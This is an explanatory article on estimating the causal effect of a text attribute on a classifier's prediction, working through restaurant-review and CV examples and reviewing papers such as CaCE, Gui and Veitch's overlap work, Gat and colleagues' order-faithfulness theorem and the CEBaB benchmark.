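# Estimating the causal effect of a text attribute on a classifier's prediction without true counterfactuals

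## How correlated attributes bias a simple comparison

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category or gives it a score, such as the probability that a restaurant review is positive. People who rely on one often want to know how much a single attribute of the text, meaning a human-readable property such as its verdict on the service, moved the score. The exact answer requires a counterfactual text: the review the same diner would have written if the service had been different and everything that doesn't depend on the service had stayed the same. Running the classifier on both texts and subtracting one output from the other would give the individual effect of the attribute on that review. The average effect is the mean change in the output over a whole population of texts when the attribute is set to one value instead of another.

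Nobody wrote the counterfactual text, so researchers have to estimate these effects without it. They can adjust for the other attributes, find a match (a similar real text with the other attribute value), or have a language model rewrite the original. The letter f stands for the explained classifier, the one whose predictions they want to explain.

The cheapest estimate of an attribute's effect needs no rewritten texts at all. Take a pile of restaurant reviews, run the explained classifier f on every one, average its output over the reviews that praise the service, and subtract its average over the reviews that complain about it. With X for the text, C for the attribute and E for the mean, that is

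naive difference = E[f(X) | C = 1] − E[f(X) | C = 0].

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, used this quantity as a baseline and named it CONEXP, for conditional expectation. They set it against the average effect, CaCE, which looks almost identical on paper:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)].

Conditioning on C = 1 means selecting the texts that happen to have the attribute, along with everything that tends to accompany it. Writing do(C = 1) means that someone sets the attribute from outside, whatever value it would otherwise have had, and the text comes out accordingly. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sentiment classifier for political commentary. A liberal columnist chooses different adjectives when writing about a conservative politician than about a liberal one, and the politician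 also affects the rest of the text. Articles with and without positive adjectives therefore differ in more than their adjectives, and comparing their scores doesn't isolate the adjectives' effect.

### Service, food and a wrong sign

Suppose f gives the probability that a review is positive, and only food and service matter to it.

| Food | Service | P(positive) |
|---|---|---|
| good | good | 0.9 |
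| good | bad | 0.7 |
| bad | good | 0.4 |
| bad | bad | 0.2 |

Changing the service from bad to good adds 0.2 to the prediction in every review, whatever the food was like, so the individual and average effects are both 0.2. Changing the food adds 0.5.

Now suppose that 80% of the good-service reviews praise the food, and only 20% of the bad-service reviews do. The mean output on good-service reviews is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. On bad-service reviews it is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30. The naive difference is 0.50, two and a half times the true effect, and it splits neatly into

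0.50 = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6.

The 0.2 is the effect of service, and the 0.5 is the effect of food. The 0.6 is the gap between 80% and 20%, which measures how much more often reviews praise the food when they also praise the service. The bias is the product of 0.5 and 0.6, so it is zero only if food has no effect on f or if food and service are unrelated in the reviews under study. Collecting more reviews would make the estimate of 0.50 more precise but would not reduce the bias.

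Changing nothing but the mix of reviews moves the estimate across zero:

| Share praising the food (good service / bad service) | Mean f, good service | Mean f, bad service | Naive difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 30% / 70% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 20% / 80% | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

The classifier is the same in all four rows. In the last row, good service appears to lower the score because the restaurants with good service tend to have bad food.

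The remedy in this small world is to compare like with like. Among reviews that praise the food, the difference is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Among reviews that pan it, the difference is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Any weighted average of the two gives 0.2, in every row of the table. Real classifiers are less tidy, and if service mattered more when the food was bad, the weights would matter too. The average effect then calls for the shares of good-food and bad-food reviews in the whole population, rather than in either pile. (Regression adjustment carries the same idea to many attributes at once, provided someone has labelled them.)

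Correlations like these are likely in real reviews. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews with human-written counterfactuals, includes a causal graph in which one underlying state of affairs influences food, service, ambiance and noise. For example, a well-run restaurant tends to have both good cooks and good waiters. How well the restaurant is run is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the attribute under study and the rest of the text. It may not appear in any dataset, but part of its influence reaches the text through the food, and holding the food fixed blocks that route. Food had a larger effect than service on the predictions of BERT, a standard language model that was fine-tuned to predict star ratings. Changing the food from negative to positive moved the prediction by 1.90 stars on average, compared with 1.42 for service.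 Abraham and colleagues also point out that the naive difference is the same for every review, because the formula doesn't depend on the particular text.

### Correlation in the training data and in the evaluation data

The worked example took f as given. In practice, f is learned from data in which food and service were probably correlated too. This correlation is easy to confuse with the one in the evaluation texts, which affects only the measurement. The correlation in the training data can change the classifier itself, and a good estimate should include that change.

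Goyal and colleagues compared the naive difference with the true causal effect using images of a single bar, horizontal or vertical and red or green. They trained a small network to classify the bar's orientation. Because they drew the images themselves, they could recolour any bar and measure the true effect of colour on the network's prediction. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red, recolouring had an effect of 0.00, but the naive difference between red and green bars was 0.21. This is close to the 0.20 expected from a perfect orientation detector that ignores colour, because if the two orientations are equally common, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal.

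With a split of 99% to 1%, recolouring moved the output by 0.58, so this network had come to depend on colour. The naive difference was 1.00, which overstates the effect. A perfect, colour-blind detector would have had a naive difference of 0.98 on the same images, so at that level of correlation the naive difference is almost useless for telling whether a classifier uses colour.

The strength of the training correlation is a poor guide as well. In another run, with a 90% to 10% split and enough training data, the network's output still did not depend on colour. Goyal and colleagues then moved to photographs, pasting an object into scenes of bathrooms and showers. At 60% to 40% the true effect was 0.13 and the naive difference 0.23; at 99% to 1% they were 0.694 and 0.841. They had picked bathrooms and showers because the two are easy to confuse. With scenes that were easy to tell apart, the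 classifiers learned to do without the object and its effect fell to zero. So a classifier may or may not pick up a correlation, depending in part on how hard the task is without it. (These are all results on images, not text.)

For an auditor, the correlation to remove is therefore the one in the evaluation texts. Retraining f on balanced data would produce a different classifier, and the estimate would then describe that classifier instead of f. Balancing the evaluation texts leaves f unchanged, and anyone with access to f can run it on a set of texts in which food and service are unrelated. In the 50% / 50% row of the table, which represents such a set, the naive difference is 0.20. That figure still reflects whatever f learned from skewed training data.

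### What to hold fixed

Comparing within levels of food corrects the estimate for service, but comparing within levels of every attribute would be a mistake, as the example of a CV shows.

Suppose a classifier scores applicants by starting from 0.3, adding 0.4 if the CV shows long work experience, and adding 0.1 if the CV reads as a man's. Suppose also that 70% of the men and 40% of the women have long experience, and that gender causes this gap, for example through career breaks or unequal promotion. Experience is then a mediator, meaning that gender affects the CV partly through experience. The average score is 0.68 for men and 0.46 for women, a difference of 0.22, but among applicants with equal experience the difference is 0.1.

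Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. The 0.1 is the direct effect of gender through names, pronouns and other signs of it, with the career held fixed. The 0.22 is the total effect, which compares the CV a woman wrote with the one she would have written as a man. That second CV is the full counterfactual text, in which everything that depends on gender can change, including the career.

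The total effect splits into 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3, as the restaurant estimate did, but the second term is now part of the effect rather than bias. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart from the numbers alone. To decide whether to keep or remove the term, they need assumptions about what causes what, which they write down as a causal graph. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon et al., 2026) uses such a graph for its own CV data, in which gender influences the hiring label only indirectly, through attributes such as education and work experience. Gender could still have a direct effect on a classifier f trained on those CVs, because the texts also express the applicant's gender and f can respond to it.

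The role of an attribute also depends on which effect is under study. If we want to estimate the effect of *experience* on the score, gender is a confounder because it influences both experience and the rest of the CV. With equal numbers of men and women, about 64% of the long-experience CVs are men's, against 33% of the rest, and the naive difference for experience is 0.43. Comparing men with men and women with women gives the correct 0.40.

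A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed creates or distorts an association between them. If the employer's archive contains only applicants whom a recruiter invited, and the recruiter invited every man but only women with long experience, then the invitation is a collider, because gender and experience both influence it. Every woman in the archive has long experience and scores 0.7, while the men still average 0.68. The classifier therefore seems to favour women slightly, although it favours men by either definition of the effect. The selection causes this bias before the analyst adjusts for anything. Star ratings can cause the same problem in restaurant data, since food and service both influence them. Among three-star reviews, good food appears alongside bad service more often than in reviews at large.

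Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, give the rule that confounders should be held fixed, mediators should be held fixed only when estimating the direct effect, and colliders should never be held fixed. Their example is a patient's message describing a cough, a sore throat and a lost sense of taste, which a classifier uses to suggest a disease. One disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, so taste must stay fixed when the cough changes. The cough can also cause the sore throat. To estimate the direct effect, they told GPT-4 to weaken the cough and keep the other two symptoms unchanged. To estimate the total effect, they told it to keep only the taste fixed, and added that a cough could affect the throat. Of two rewrites under the second instruction, one left the sore throat mostly unchanged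 and the other made it milder.

### When the text itself fixes the attribute

All of this requires labels for the confounders, but in a real collection of texts many confounders, such as the topic, the writer's skill and the kind of restaurant, have no label. They leave traces in the text, so it seems natural to control for them by holding the whole text fixed, without deciding which parts matter.

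Adjustment relies on overlap, the condition that comparable texts exist both with and without the attribute. For example, some reviews that praise the food also praise the service and others do not, so the two groups can be compared. Adjusting for the full text removes overlap, because the probability that the attribute is present given the full text is either 0 or 1. Every review that reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" complains about the service, so there is no review with the same text but without the complaint to compare it with.

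Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, argue that the overlap violation is only apparent, because adjustment does not need the full text. They conceptually divide the text into parts that depend on the attribute alone, on both the attribute and the confounders, and on the confounders alone. The attribute-only part reveals the attribute but is not needed to adjust for confounding, so it can be left out of the adjustment. Overlap then holds, provided the remaining parts do not fully determine the attribute. The method estimates a narrower quantity, a controlled direct effect, which is the change in the outcome through the attribute-only part with the other parts held fixed, averaged over the texts that have the attribute.

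No one can identify these parts in an actual document, and the method does not try to. It trains a language model to predict the outcome twice for each text, once as if the attribute were present and once as if it were absent. Gui and Veitch prove that adjusting for these two predictions is enough, assuming that the causal graph is right, that overlap holds once the attribute-only part is removed, and that readers always perceive the attribute the writer intended. A second model then estimates the probability of the attribute from the two predictions alone, and a standard technique called double machine learning combines both models. The final error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so neither model has to be highly accurate. The outcome model's error must shrink faster than n^(−1/4) as the number of texts n grows, whereas an estimator built on the outcome model alone needs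 n^(−1/2) for valid confidence intervals.

The experiments used 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products, with simulated outcomes so that the true effect was known. The new method did better than the outcome model alone in seven of eight settings. In the setting with high noise, strong confounding and a true effect of 1, it reduced the average error from 0.548 to 0.049. Its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of runs, but the simpler estimator's intervals contained it in at most 2%.

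In Gui and Veitch's real application, the unadjusted comparison again appears to have the wrong sign, as in the restaurant example. They studied whether politeness affected the chance that a consumer complaint to a US financial regulator got a response within 15 days. Without adjustment, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get one. After adjustment, politeness was estimated to raise the chance by 20 points. The true effect is unknown, and Gui and Veitch can say only that the adjusted estimate fits intuition, but the size of the change shows how much correlated attributes can distort a naive comparison.

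The paper's outcome is a person's response, so applying its method to a classifier's output takes some care. The argument assumes that the attribute-only wording affects the outcome solely through whether the reader perceives the attribute. If a complaint comes across as polite, for example, the exact courtesies make no further difference. That is a fair simplification for a busy clerk, but a text classifier computes its score from the exact words. It may give quite different scores to "the waiter was lovely" and "service was fine", although both count as good service. An advantage of a classifier over a clerk is that one can run it on texts that nobody ever sent.

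### Whether observed data can rank two effects

Gat and colleagues build a theorem on that difference, using a weaker requirement than accuracy. A method is order-faithful if, in expectation, it scores one attribute change higher than another exactly when the first has the larger average effect. Finding out whether a hiring model gives gender more weight than experience requires at least an order-faithful method. They prove that for any method that uses only observed data (the texts, the classifier's outputs on them and the labels of the studied attribute), some small change to the process that generated the data makes its ranking wrong. A method that averages f over approximated counterfactuals, whether rewrites or matches, is always order-faithful.

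The restaurant example illustrates the idea behind the negative half. If the correlation is perfect, every good-service review praises the food and every bad-service review pans it, so there are only two kinds of review, which f scores 0.9 and 0.2. The classifier from the worked example, with service worth 0.2 and food worth 0.5, fits these data. So does another classifier, with service worth 0.6 and food worth 0.1. The two give the same score to every existing review but rank the attributes in opposite orders. Any procedure that uses only observed reviews and scores must return the same ranking for both classifiers, so it is wrong for one of them. A single invented review with good food and bad service would distinguish them, because the first classifier scores it 0.7 and the second scores it 0.3.

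The general proof follows the same plan. Start from a case where the observational method ranks correctly, with the first effect larger than the second by d. Add a hidden variable that determines the first attribute, and a new classifier with two extra terms, one tied to the attribute and one to the hidden variable. In ordinary data the terms cancel, so texts, outputs and labels look exactly as before. Setting the attribute by intervention breaks its link to the hidden variable, the terms stop cancelling, and the first effect drops by 2d, which puts it below the second. (The appendix prints the two terms with the wrong signs, which by the paper's own definition of the effect would widen the gap; swapping them restores the argument.)

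This construction is partly artificial, because the new classifier has what Gat and colleagues call oracle access to the hidden variable, while an ordinary text classifier receives only the text. The two-classifier version above does not need this access. It also shows that the problem is an extreme failure of overlap. Labels for the food would not have helped, because no review had the missing combination. When overlap holds and the confounders are labeled, adjustment can still get the order right.

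The proof of the positive half is short and depends almost entirely on a definition. Gat and colleagues define an approximated counterfactual as a text on which the classifier's output equals its output on the true counterfactual plus an error with mean zero. Averaging over many texts removes the errors and leaves exactly the average effect. If the estimate of every effect is unbiased, the effects are ranked correctly. The theorem does not show that any actual rewrite or match has errors with mean zero.

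If the estimates for two attribute changes have mean errors b₁ and b₂, the expected gap between them is the true gap plus b₁ − b₂. A bias common to both doesn't affect the expected ranking, but unequal biases can reverse it. Suppose the true effect is 0.20 for service and 0.15 for ambiance. The rewriter handles ambiance well, but when it improves the service it tends to leave in a complaint about slow waiters, which lowers the estimated effect by 0.08 on average. The expected estimates are then 0.12 for service and 0.15 for ambiance, which is the wrong order. Averaging over several rewrites of each text, as Gat and colleagues recommend, reduces the scatter but not the 0.08 bias.

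The sore throat is a likely source of such errors. Gat and colleagues concede that a language model may not change a mediator as often as it would really change. A model that too often leaves the sore throat unchanged will misstate the total effect of the cough in the same direction every time. Toker and colleagues found that language-model rewrites put pairs of effects in the correct order only about half the time (0.49, against 0.74 for the best matching method), though they scored individual texts, where both random error and bias lower the score.

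The guarantee for matching depends on its errors averaging zero. For each review, matching picks the most similar real review with the opposite service label. It uses only texts, outputs and labels, so it meets the definition of an observational method and, by the theorem, can fail. If its errors average zero, it also meets the definition of an approximated counterfactual method, which by the same theorem cannot fail. Both results hold because the errors would no longer average zero in the altered world used in the proof, and the observed data would not reveal the change.

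## CEBaB: scoring estimates against human-written counterfactuals

Testing whether an estimator's errors average to zero requires counterfactual texts, which observed data don't include. For CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark), Abraham and colleagues paid people to write them by editing reviews. Researchers can run f on a review and its edited version, take the difference in outputs as the individual effect, and measure how close an estimator comes to it when given only the original.

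### Editing and labelling the reviews

Abraham and colleagues started from 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. They gave crowdworkers a review and a goal, such as making the verdict on the food negative, and asked them to edit the text to meet the goal while keeping everything else the same. Each of the four attributes (food, service, ambiance and noise) is positive, negative or unknown, meaning the text expresses no verdict. A review therefore allows eight edits, two for each attribute. For the review with the excellent lobster and the rude waiter, one service edit makes the waiter friendly and the other leaves the waiter out. The dataset contains 15,089 texts, including both originals and edits.

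Five workers labelled every text for each attribute, and five rated it from one to five stars. A label counts if at least three of the five agree on it. By that standard, 99% of the edits made the change that the editor intended. Workers agreed less often on star ratings, and 88% of the texts have a majority rating.

An original and its edits form a family. Two texts from the same family are an edit pair if their labels differ for only one attribute. A pair can be an original and an edit, or two edits. For example, the version with terrible lobster and the version without any lobster differ only in food. CEBaB has 9,768 edit pairs, from 3,505 for food down to 1,613 for noise. The pairs in the development and test sets provide the reference effects for scoring estimators.

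All texts in a family stay in the same part of the data, so no classifier is tested on a review whose sibling was in its training data. If the workers failed to reach a majority on at least one text in a family, the whole family went into the training set. The scores therefore describe performance on reviews that people found fairly clear.

The training data come in two versions. The inclusive set holds all 11,728 training texts, and the exclusive set holds 1,755, one from each family. If a training set contains the rude-waiter review at four stars and its friendly-waiter twin at five, subtracting one rating from the other gives the effect of service on that review, with the food and decor held fixed. A model trained on thousands of such twins could learn the effects from these contrasts, which ordinary collections of reviews don't offer. Abraham and colleagues therefore trained the classifiers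 they explained on the exclusive set, and none of the estimators they compared used the training edits as counterfactuals.

### Three distances that can disagree

Write x for a review, x′ for its edited version, and E(x, c′) for the effect that an estimator reports when it sees x and has to predict the result of setting the attribute to c′. The classifier outputs one probability per class, so an effect is a list of changes, one for each class. The error distance is the average gap between reported and reference effects over n pairs:

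error distance = (1/n) Σ Dist( f(x′) − f(x), E(x, c′) ).

Abraham and colleagues use three versions of Dist. With a for the reference effect, b for the estimate, and ‖a‖ for the length of a (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), they are

- cosine distance, 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which depends only on direction and runs from 0 (same direction) through 1 (unrelated) to 2 (opposite)
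- L2 distance, ‖a − b‖, which depends on both direction and size
- norm difference, | ‖a‖ − ‖b‖ |, which depends only on size.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, positive and negative, and improving the service raises the probability of positive from 0.6 to 0.7. The reference effect is (+0.1, −0.1). Three estimators report different effects:

| Reported effect | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
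|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.4, −0.4) | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| (0, 0) | undefined | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| (−0.1, +0.1) | 2 | 0.28 | 0 |

Each distance ranks a different estimate best. Under cosine, it is the estimate that is four times too large, because its direction is right. Under L2, it is the estimate of no effect. Under the norm difference, an estimate with the wrong sign gets a perfect score. An auditor who wants to know whether gender helps or hurts an applicant should look at cosine first, while one who already knows the direction and wants the size needs L2 or the norm difference.

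### What the classifier learned, and what people think

The edit pairs also give average effects for a classifier and for human raters. Abraham and colleagues averaged the change in BERT's predicted star rating and the change in the raters' majority rating. Each cell below lists BERT's figure first and the raters' second, in stars.

| Attribute | Negative to positive | Negative to unknown | Positive to unknown |
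|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 / 1.84 | 1.00 / 1.37 | −0.82 / −1.02 |
| Service | 1.42 / 0.98 | 0.89 / 0.91 | −0.45 / −0.53 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 / 0.93 | 0.79 / 0.91 | −0.50 / −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.44 / 0.48 | −0.23 / −0.47 |

In both the human ratings and BERT's predictions, changing an aspect from negative to positive has the largest effect for food, followed by service, ambiance and noise. Abraham and colleagues take the close match as a sign that BERT has captured the real-world effects. The two effects are nearly equal for food, but for service BERT's is 45% larger (1.42, compared with 0.98 for the raters). Since an estimator has to explain the classifier f, it should return BERT's figure of 1.42 for service.

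The raters' figures aren't precise enough to conclude that BERT overvalues service by 45%. In their ratings, moving service from negative to unknown adds 0.91 stars and moving it from unknown to positive adds 0.53, for a total of 1.44, but the direct change from negative to positive adds only 0.98. The two steps would have to add up to the direct change if all three averages covered the same reviews, but they cover different sets of pairs. The mismatch for food is just as large (2.39 against 1.84). BERT's own steps come much closer to adding up, at 1.34 against 1.42 for service. Some of the gap between BERT and the raters may therefore come from differences in which reviews each average covers.

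The averages also depend on the mix of texts. Of the 2,299 original reviews, 63% had one or two stars on OpenTable, and a collection with more positive reviews could give different averages for the same classifier.

### Seven estimators against the same pairs

Abraham and colleagues then compared six existing methods and a simple baseline, which they call Approx. For each test review, Approx looks for a review by someone else that has the attribute labels the edited version should have, runs f on it, and subtracts f's output on the original. The scores below are for BERT predicting ratings from one to five stars, averaged over five training runs. Lower scores are better.

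| Estimator | How it arrives at an effect | Extra information at test time | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | borrows another reviewer's text with the right labels | direction of change, all four labels | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | predicts f's output from the labels by regression, then switches one label | direction of change, all four labels | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
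| CONEXP | takes the naive difference | direction of change | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| INLP | projects the attribute out of f's internal encoding, the list of numbers f computes from the text | none | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | retrains the language model to hide the attribute | none | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | measures f's response to a small step along the attribute's direction in the encoding | none | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
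| ConceptSHAP | divides the prediction among the attributes by a rule for sharing credit | none | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Random | subtracts one random probability vector from another | none | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Most published methods did not beat the borrowed-review baseline. Abraham and colleagues call the baseline the best at capturing both the direction and the size of the effects. It is clearly best on the norm difference. On cosine it ties with INLP, whose score of 0.59 varied by 0.03 between runs. S-Learner is better on L2, however, and the averages of the three distances are close, at 0.62 for the baseline and 0.64 for S-Learner.

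That narrow lead depends on the classifier. The baseline also has the lower average on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, but S-Learner has the lower average on GPT-2 (0.53 against 0.57) and on an LSTM, an older type of neural network (0.63 against 0.67). INLP also does well on cosine for RoBERTa, but for GPT-2 it scores 1.00, no better than random. It is therefore safer to conclude that borrowing a review works about as well as anything else tried than to name a single winner.

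The split between the distances probably arises because a borrowed review is a real text by another author. Since the text is real, f's output changes by a realistic amount, which keeps the norm difference low. But the review also mentions other dishes and has a different style, and these change f's output too, which raises the L2 distance. S-Learner's estimates depend only on the four labels, so these differences don't affect them, but the estimates tend to be too uniform.

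L2 can also favor estimates close to zero. On the LSTM, CausaLM scores 0.76 on L2, 0.76 on the norm difference and 1.00 on cosine, as would an estimator that reports almost no effect, in no particular direction. CausaLM still has a better L2 score than the borrowed review, which scores 0.86 but gets the direction right far more often.

The opposite happens when BERT only classifies reviews as positive or negative. The baseline then has by far the best L2 distance (0.19, against 0.31 for S-Learner) but a cosine distance of 0.75, worse than S-Learner's 0.66. With two classes, the cosine distance for a single pair is either 0 or 2, so an average of 0.75 means the baseline gets the direction wrong in about 37% of the pairs. Many of those errors are probably on effects close to zero, where a wrong sign adds little to the L2 distance.

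### Was the contest fair?

Differences in the extra information each method receives, listed in the table, explain much of the ranking, as Abraham and colleagues point out. The baseline and S-Learner receive the new value for service (positive, negative or unknown) and the labels of the other attributes. CONEXP receives only the direction of the change. The remaining four methods receive the text and the name of the attribute, so they must return the same estimate whatever the change is.

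For some changes, an estimator that isn't given the direction of the change can't beat the random score on average, however good the method is. Take a review that doesn't mention the service. Adding praise and adding a complaint will usually push f in opposite directions, but the estimator must give the same answer for both. If the two effects are exactly opposite, its two cosine distances always add up to 2, so their average is 1, the random score.

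A review that already complains about the service is an easier case, because removing the complaint moves the prediction in roughly the same direction as replacing it with praise, though not as far. This would explain why INLP, which only removes attributes, does so well on cosine but has a norm difference of 0.73, worse than random guessing. Abraham and colleagues suggest that a version of INLP with access to the direction and the labels might decisively beat the baseline. They also concede that CausaLM can estimate only changes to unknown with any accuracy, because it is trained only to remove attributes, not reverse them.

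Some of the other methods also use information that the baseline doesn't. INLP, TCAV and ConceptSHAP need the classifier's weights, and CausaLM needs its training procedure. The baseline, S-Learner and CONEXP need only the classifier's outputs, so an outside auditor could use them on a commercial system. For the baseline, Abraham and colleagues predicted the test reviews' labels with separate classifiers instead of using human labels, although training those classifiers took thousands of labelled texts.

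Three of the methods were also designed for other tasks. The original TCAV measures the share of texts on which a step towards the attribute raises a class's score, the original ConceptSHAP divides up a classifier's accuracy, and CausaLM estimates effects averaged over a dataset. Abraham and colleagues adapted all three to estimate the effect for a single review, so the poor scores count against those adaptations more than against the original methods.

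A different restriction applied to everyone: no estimator could learn from the edited training reviews. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, lifted it. They trained a copy of the explained classifier to do two things. Given a review alone, it reproduces f's output. Given the review and a marker for a change such as "food becomes negative", it predicts what f would output on the edited version. For BERT, the scores improved sharply:

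| Estimator for BERT | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2022 result on each distance, no edits in training | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner trained with human edits | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Proxy model trained with borrowed reviews | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Proxy model trained with human edits | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

S-Learner gained almost nothing from the edits, so extra data alone does not explain the improvement. The proxy model outperformed the earlier methods even when Wu and colleagues replaced the edits with borrowed reviews, which require no new writing once the labels exist. The original comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well an estimator can perform when it learns from counterfactual examples.

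The best row should be read with caution because the same pool of crowdworkers wrote the training edits and the test edits. A proxy model could lower its error partly by learning how these workers edit. Abraham and colleagues looked for traces of individual workers with a classifier that had to pick a text's author from the five most prolific workers. It was right 27% of the time, against 16% for random guessing, and they judged the problem to be limited. But that test cannot detect editing habits that all the workers share.

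### How far a human edit can be trusted

An edit is someone else's guess at what the reviewer would have written. Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on CEBaB, call the edits "approximate counterfactuals" and say that nobody ever observes the true pairs. The CEBaB paper uses the stronger term "ground truth", but acknowledges in its appendix that editing is inherently noisy and could affect the benchmark's quality.

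To gauge the noise, Abraham and colleagues compared 176 pairs of edits in the dataset, each pair made to the same review with the same goal. In most pairs, the majority ratings differed by at most one star, and the authors conclude that the noise has no major impact on the final score. This is reassuring about human ratings but less so about f, which may respond to differences in wording that a person would ignore. Two editors could also agree with each other while both departing from the original reviewer in the same way.

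In one example from the paper's random sample of edit pairs, a diner complains of flavourless pasta and a 45-minute wait, and ends with "Very poor, indeed." The worker asked to make the food positive described the pasta as amazing but left the ending unchanged. A diner who had loved the pasta might well have ended differently. If so, the edit understates the effect of the food, because it holds fixed a verdict that depends on the food.

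Another pair is wrong in the other direction. The benchmark treats the edit from "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" to "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" as a change in ambiance from negative to unknown, though only three of the five workers chose each of those labels. Raters gave the first version one star and the second five. The edit reversed the verdict on the whole visit, yet the entire change in f's prediction counts as an effect of ambiance. Checking the labels of four attributes cannot detect changes to anything else in the review.

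Errors like these also limit how low the scores can go. Abraham and colleagues define the individual effect as an average over all the reviews the diner might have written after the changed visit, but they measure it with a single edit. Even an estimator that reported the exact average would have an error distance above zero, by an unknown amount. An L2 distance of 0.45 could therefore be closer to the best achievable score than it looks.

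Toker and colleagues go further and argue that scoring against human edits tests how well an estimator imitates human editing. Their own benchmark, LIBERTy, reverses part of the CEBaB ranking. They also object that CEBaB is narrow, since its reviews are short and simple and its four attributes do not influence one another. In its causal graph, loud music cannot spoil the ambiance, and workers were told to keep the ambiance fixed when they changed the noise. Direct and total effects are therefore the same, so the benchmark cannot test how well an estimator handles a mediator, such as work experience in a CV.

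Four attributes seem to be enough for this task. In preparing ConceptSHAP, Abraham and colleagues found that the encoding's four attribute directions alone preserve more than 90% of each classifier's accuracy above chance. But this makes CEBaB a favourable setting for methods that rely on labels, including the winning baseline, because a borrowed review with the same four labels matches the missing text on most of what f uses. In a clinical note or a personal statement, much of what matters may have no label, and a text that agrees on the labelled attributes could differ in many other ways.

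Abraham and colleagues defend their use of a single task by saying that sentiment analysis was enough to expose the failures. This justifies their negative results well, since there is little reason to trust a method on medical records if it cannot recover the effect of bad service in a two-sentence review. But it doesn't show that the methods that did well on sentiment analysis would also do well on other tasks.

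## Adjusting for labelled attributes, and the bias from unlabelled ones

In the restaurant example, comparing reviews that agree about the food gave the correct effect of service. That approach soon runs out of data. CEBaB's four attributes have three values each, which makes 81 combinations of labels, and many of them will have few reviews or none. S-Learner, one of the stronger methods on CEBaB, fills the gaps with a regression. Abraham and colleagues adapted it from general-purpose causal inference, and it takes five steps:

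1. Label every text for every attribute.
2. Run the explained classifier f on every text and record its output.
3. Fit a simple model g that predicts f's output from the labels alone.
4. Take the labels of the review in question and change one of them, such as service from bad to good.
5. Subtract g's prediction for the old labels from its prediction for the new ones.

In the worked example, step 3 gives g = 0.2 + 0.5 × food + 0.2 × service, where food and service are each 1 if good and 0 if bad. The estimated effect of service is 0.2 for any mix of reviews, as long as food and service don't coincide perfectly.

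S-Learner estimates direct effects because it holds the other labels fixed. For the CV classifier, switching the gender label while keeping the experience label gives an effect of 0.1. An analyst who wants the total effect of 0.22 has to leave experience out of the regression.

Errors in the labels can leave much of the bias in place. On CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues' BERT labeller scored 0.87 out of 1 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every class equally. An auditor without human labels would have to fit g to such predicted labels. Suppose that food and service are correlated as in the 80% / 20% case, and that the labeller gets the food wrong in a random 10% of reviews. The regression then estimates the effect of service as 0.34. Adjusting for labels that are 90% accurate removes only about half of the bias, because among reviews labelled "good food", those with good service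 are still more likely to have had good food.

### What an additive model misses

The model g above adds up one contribution per attribute. For a different classifier, good service might add 0.1 when the food is good and 0.3 when it is bad. Half of the reviews praise the food, and half of those also praise the service. Of the reviews that criticize the food, only 10% praise the service. The average effect is 0.20, but an additive regression estimates 0.15 for every review, which is wrong for both kinds of review and for the average. This happens because least squares gives more weight to groups where service varies more, which here are the reviews that praise the food.

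Adding a food × service interaction term solves the problem in this case, but more attributes require many more such terms. With four attributes of three values each, an additive model needs 8 coefficients, and including all pairwise interactions adds another 24. CEBaB's exclusive training set has only 1,755 texts from which to estimate them.

Abraham and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up contributions on the scale of log-odds instead of probabilities. A contribution of 1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.90 only to 0.96. The estimated effects therefore vary with the starting probability, but this pattern comes from the formula, not from f. With two classes, an estimated effect also has the same direction for every review, so the model could not show it if loud music raised f's prediction for lively places and lowered it for others.

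### When an attribute has no label

Suppose that f responds to the studied attribute A and to another attribute U, so that f(X) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂U. If nobody has labelled U, the regression has only A to work with, and its coefficient becomes

β₁ + β₂ × δ,

where δ is the average difference in U between texts with A and texts without it. The second term is the bias from the restaurant example in general form: the effect of the missing attribute multiplied by how closely it goes along with the studied one. If the food has no label, the estimated effect of service is the naive difference again, 0.50.

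When the regression includes other labels, δ is the difference that remains among texts with the same values of those labels. Suppose restaurants with good food also tend to have good ambiance. If the gap in food between good-service and bad-service reviews shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3 among reviews with the same ambiance, labelling ambiance cuts the bias to 0.15.

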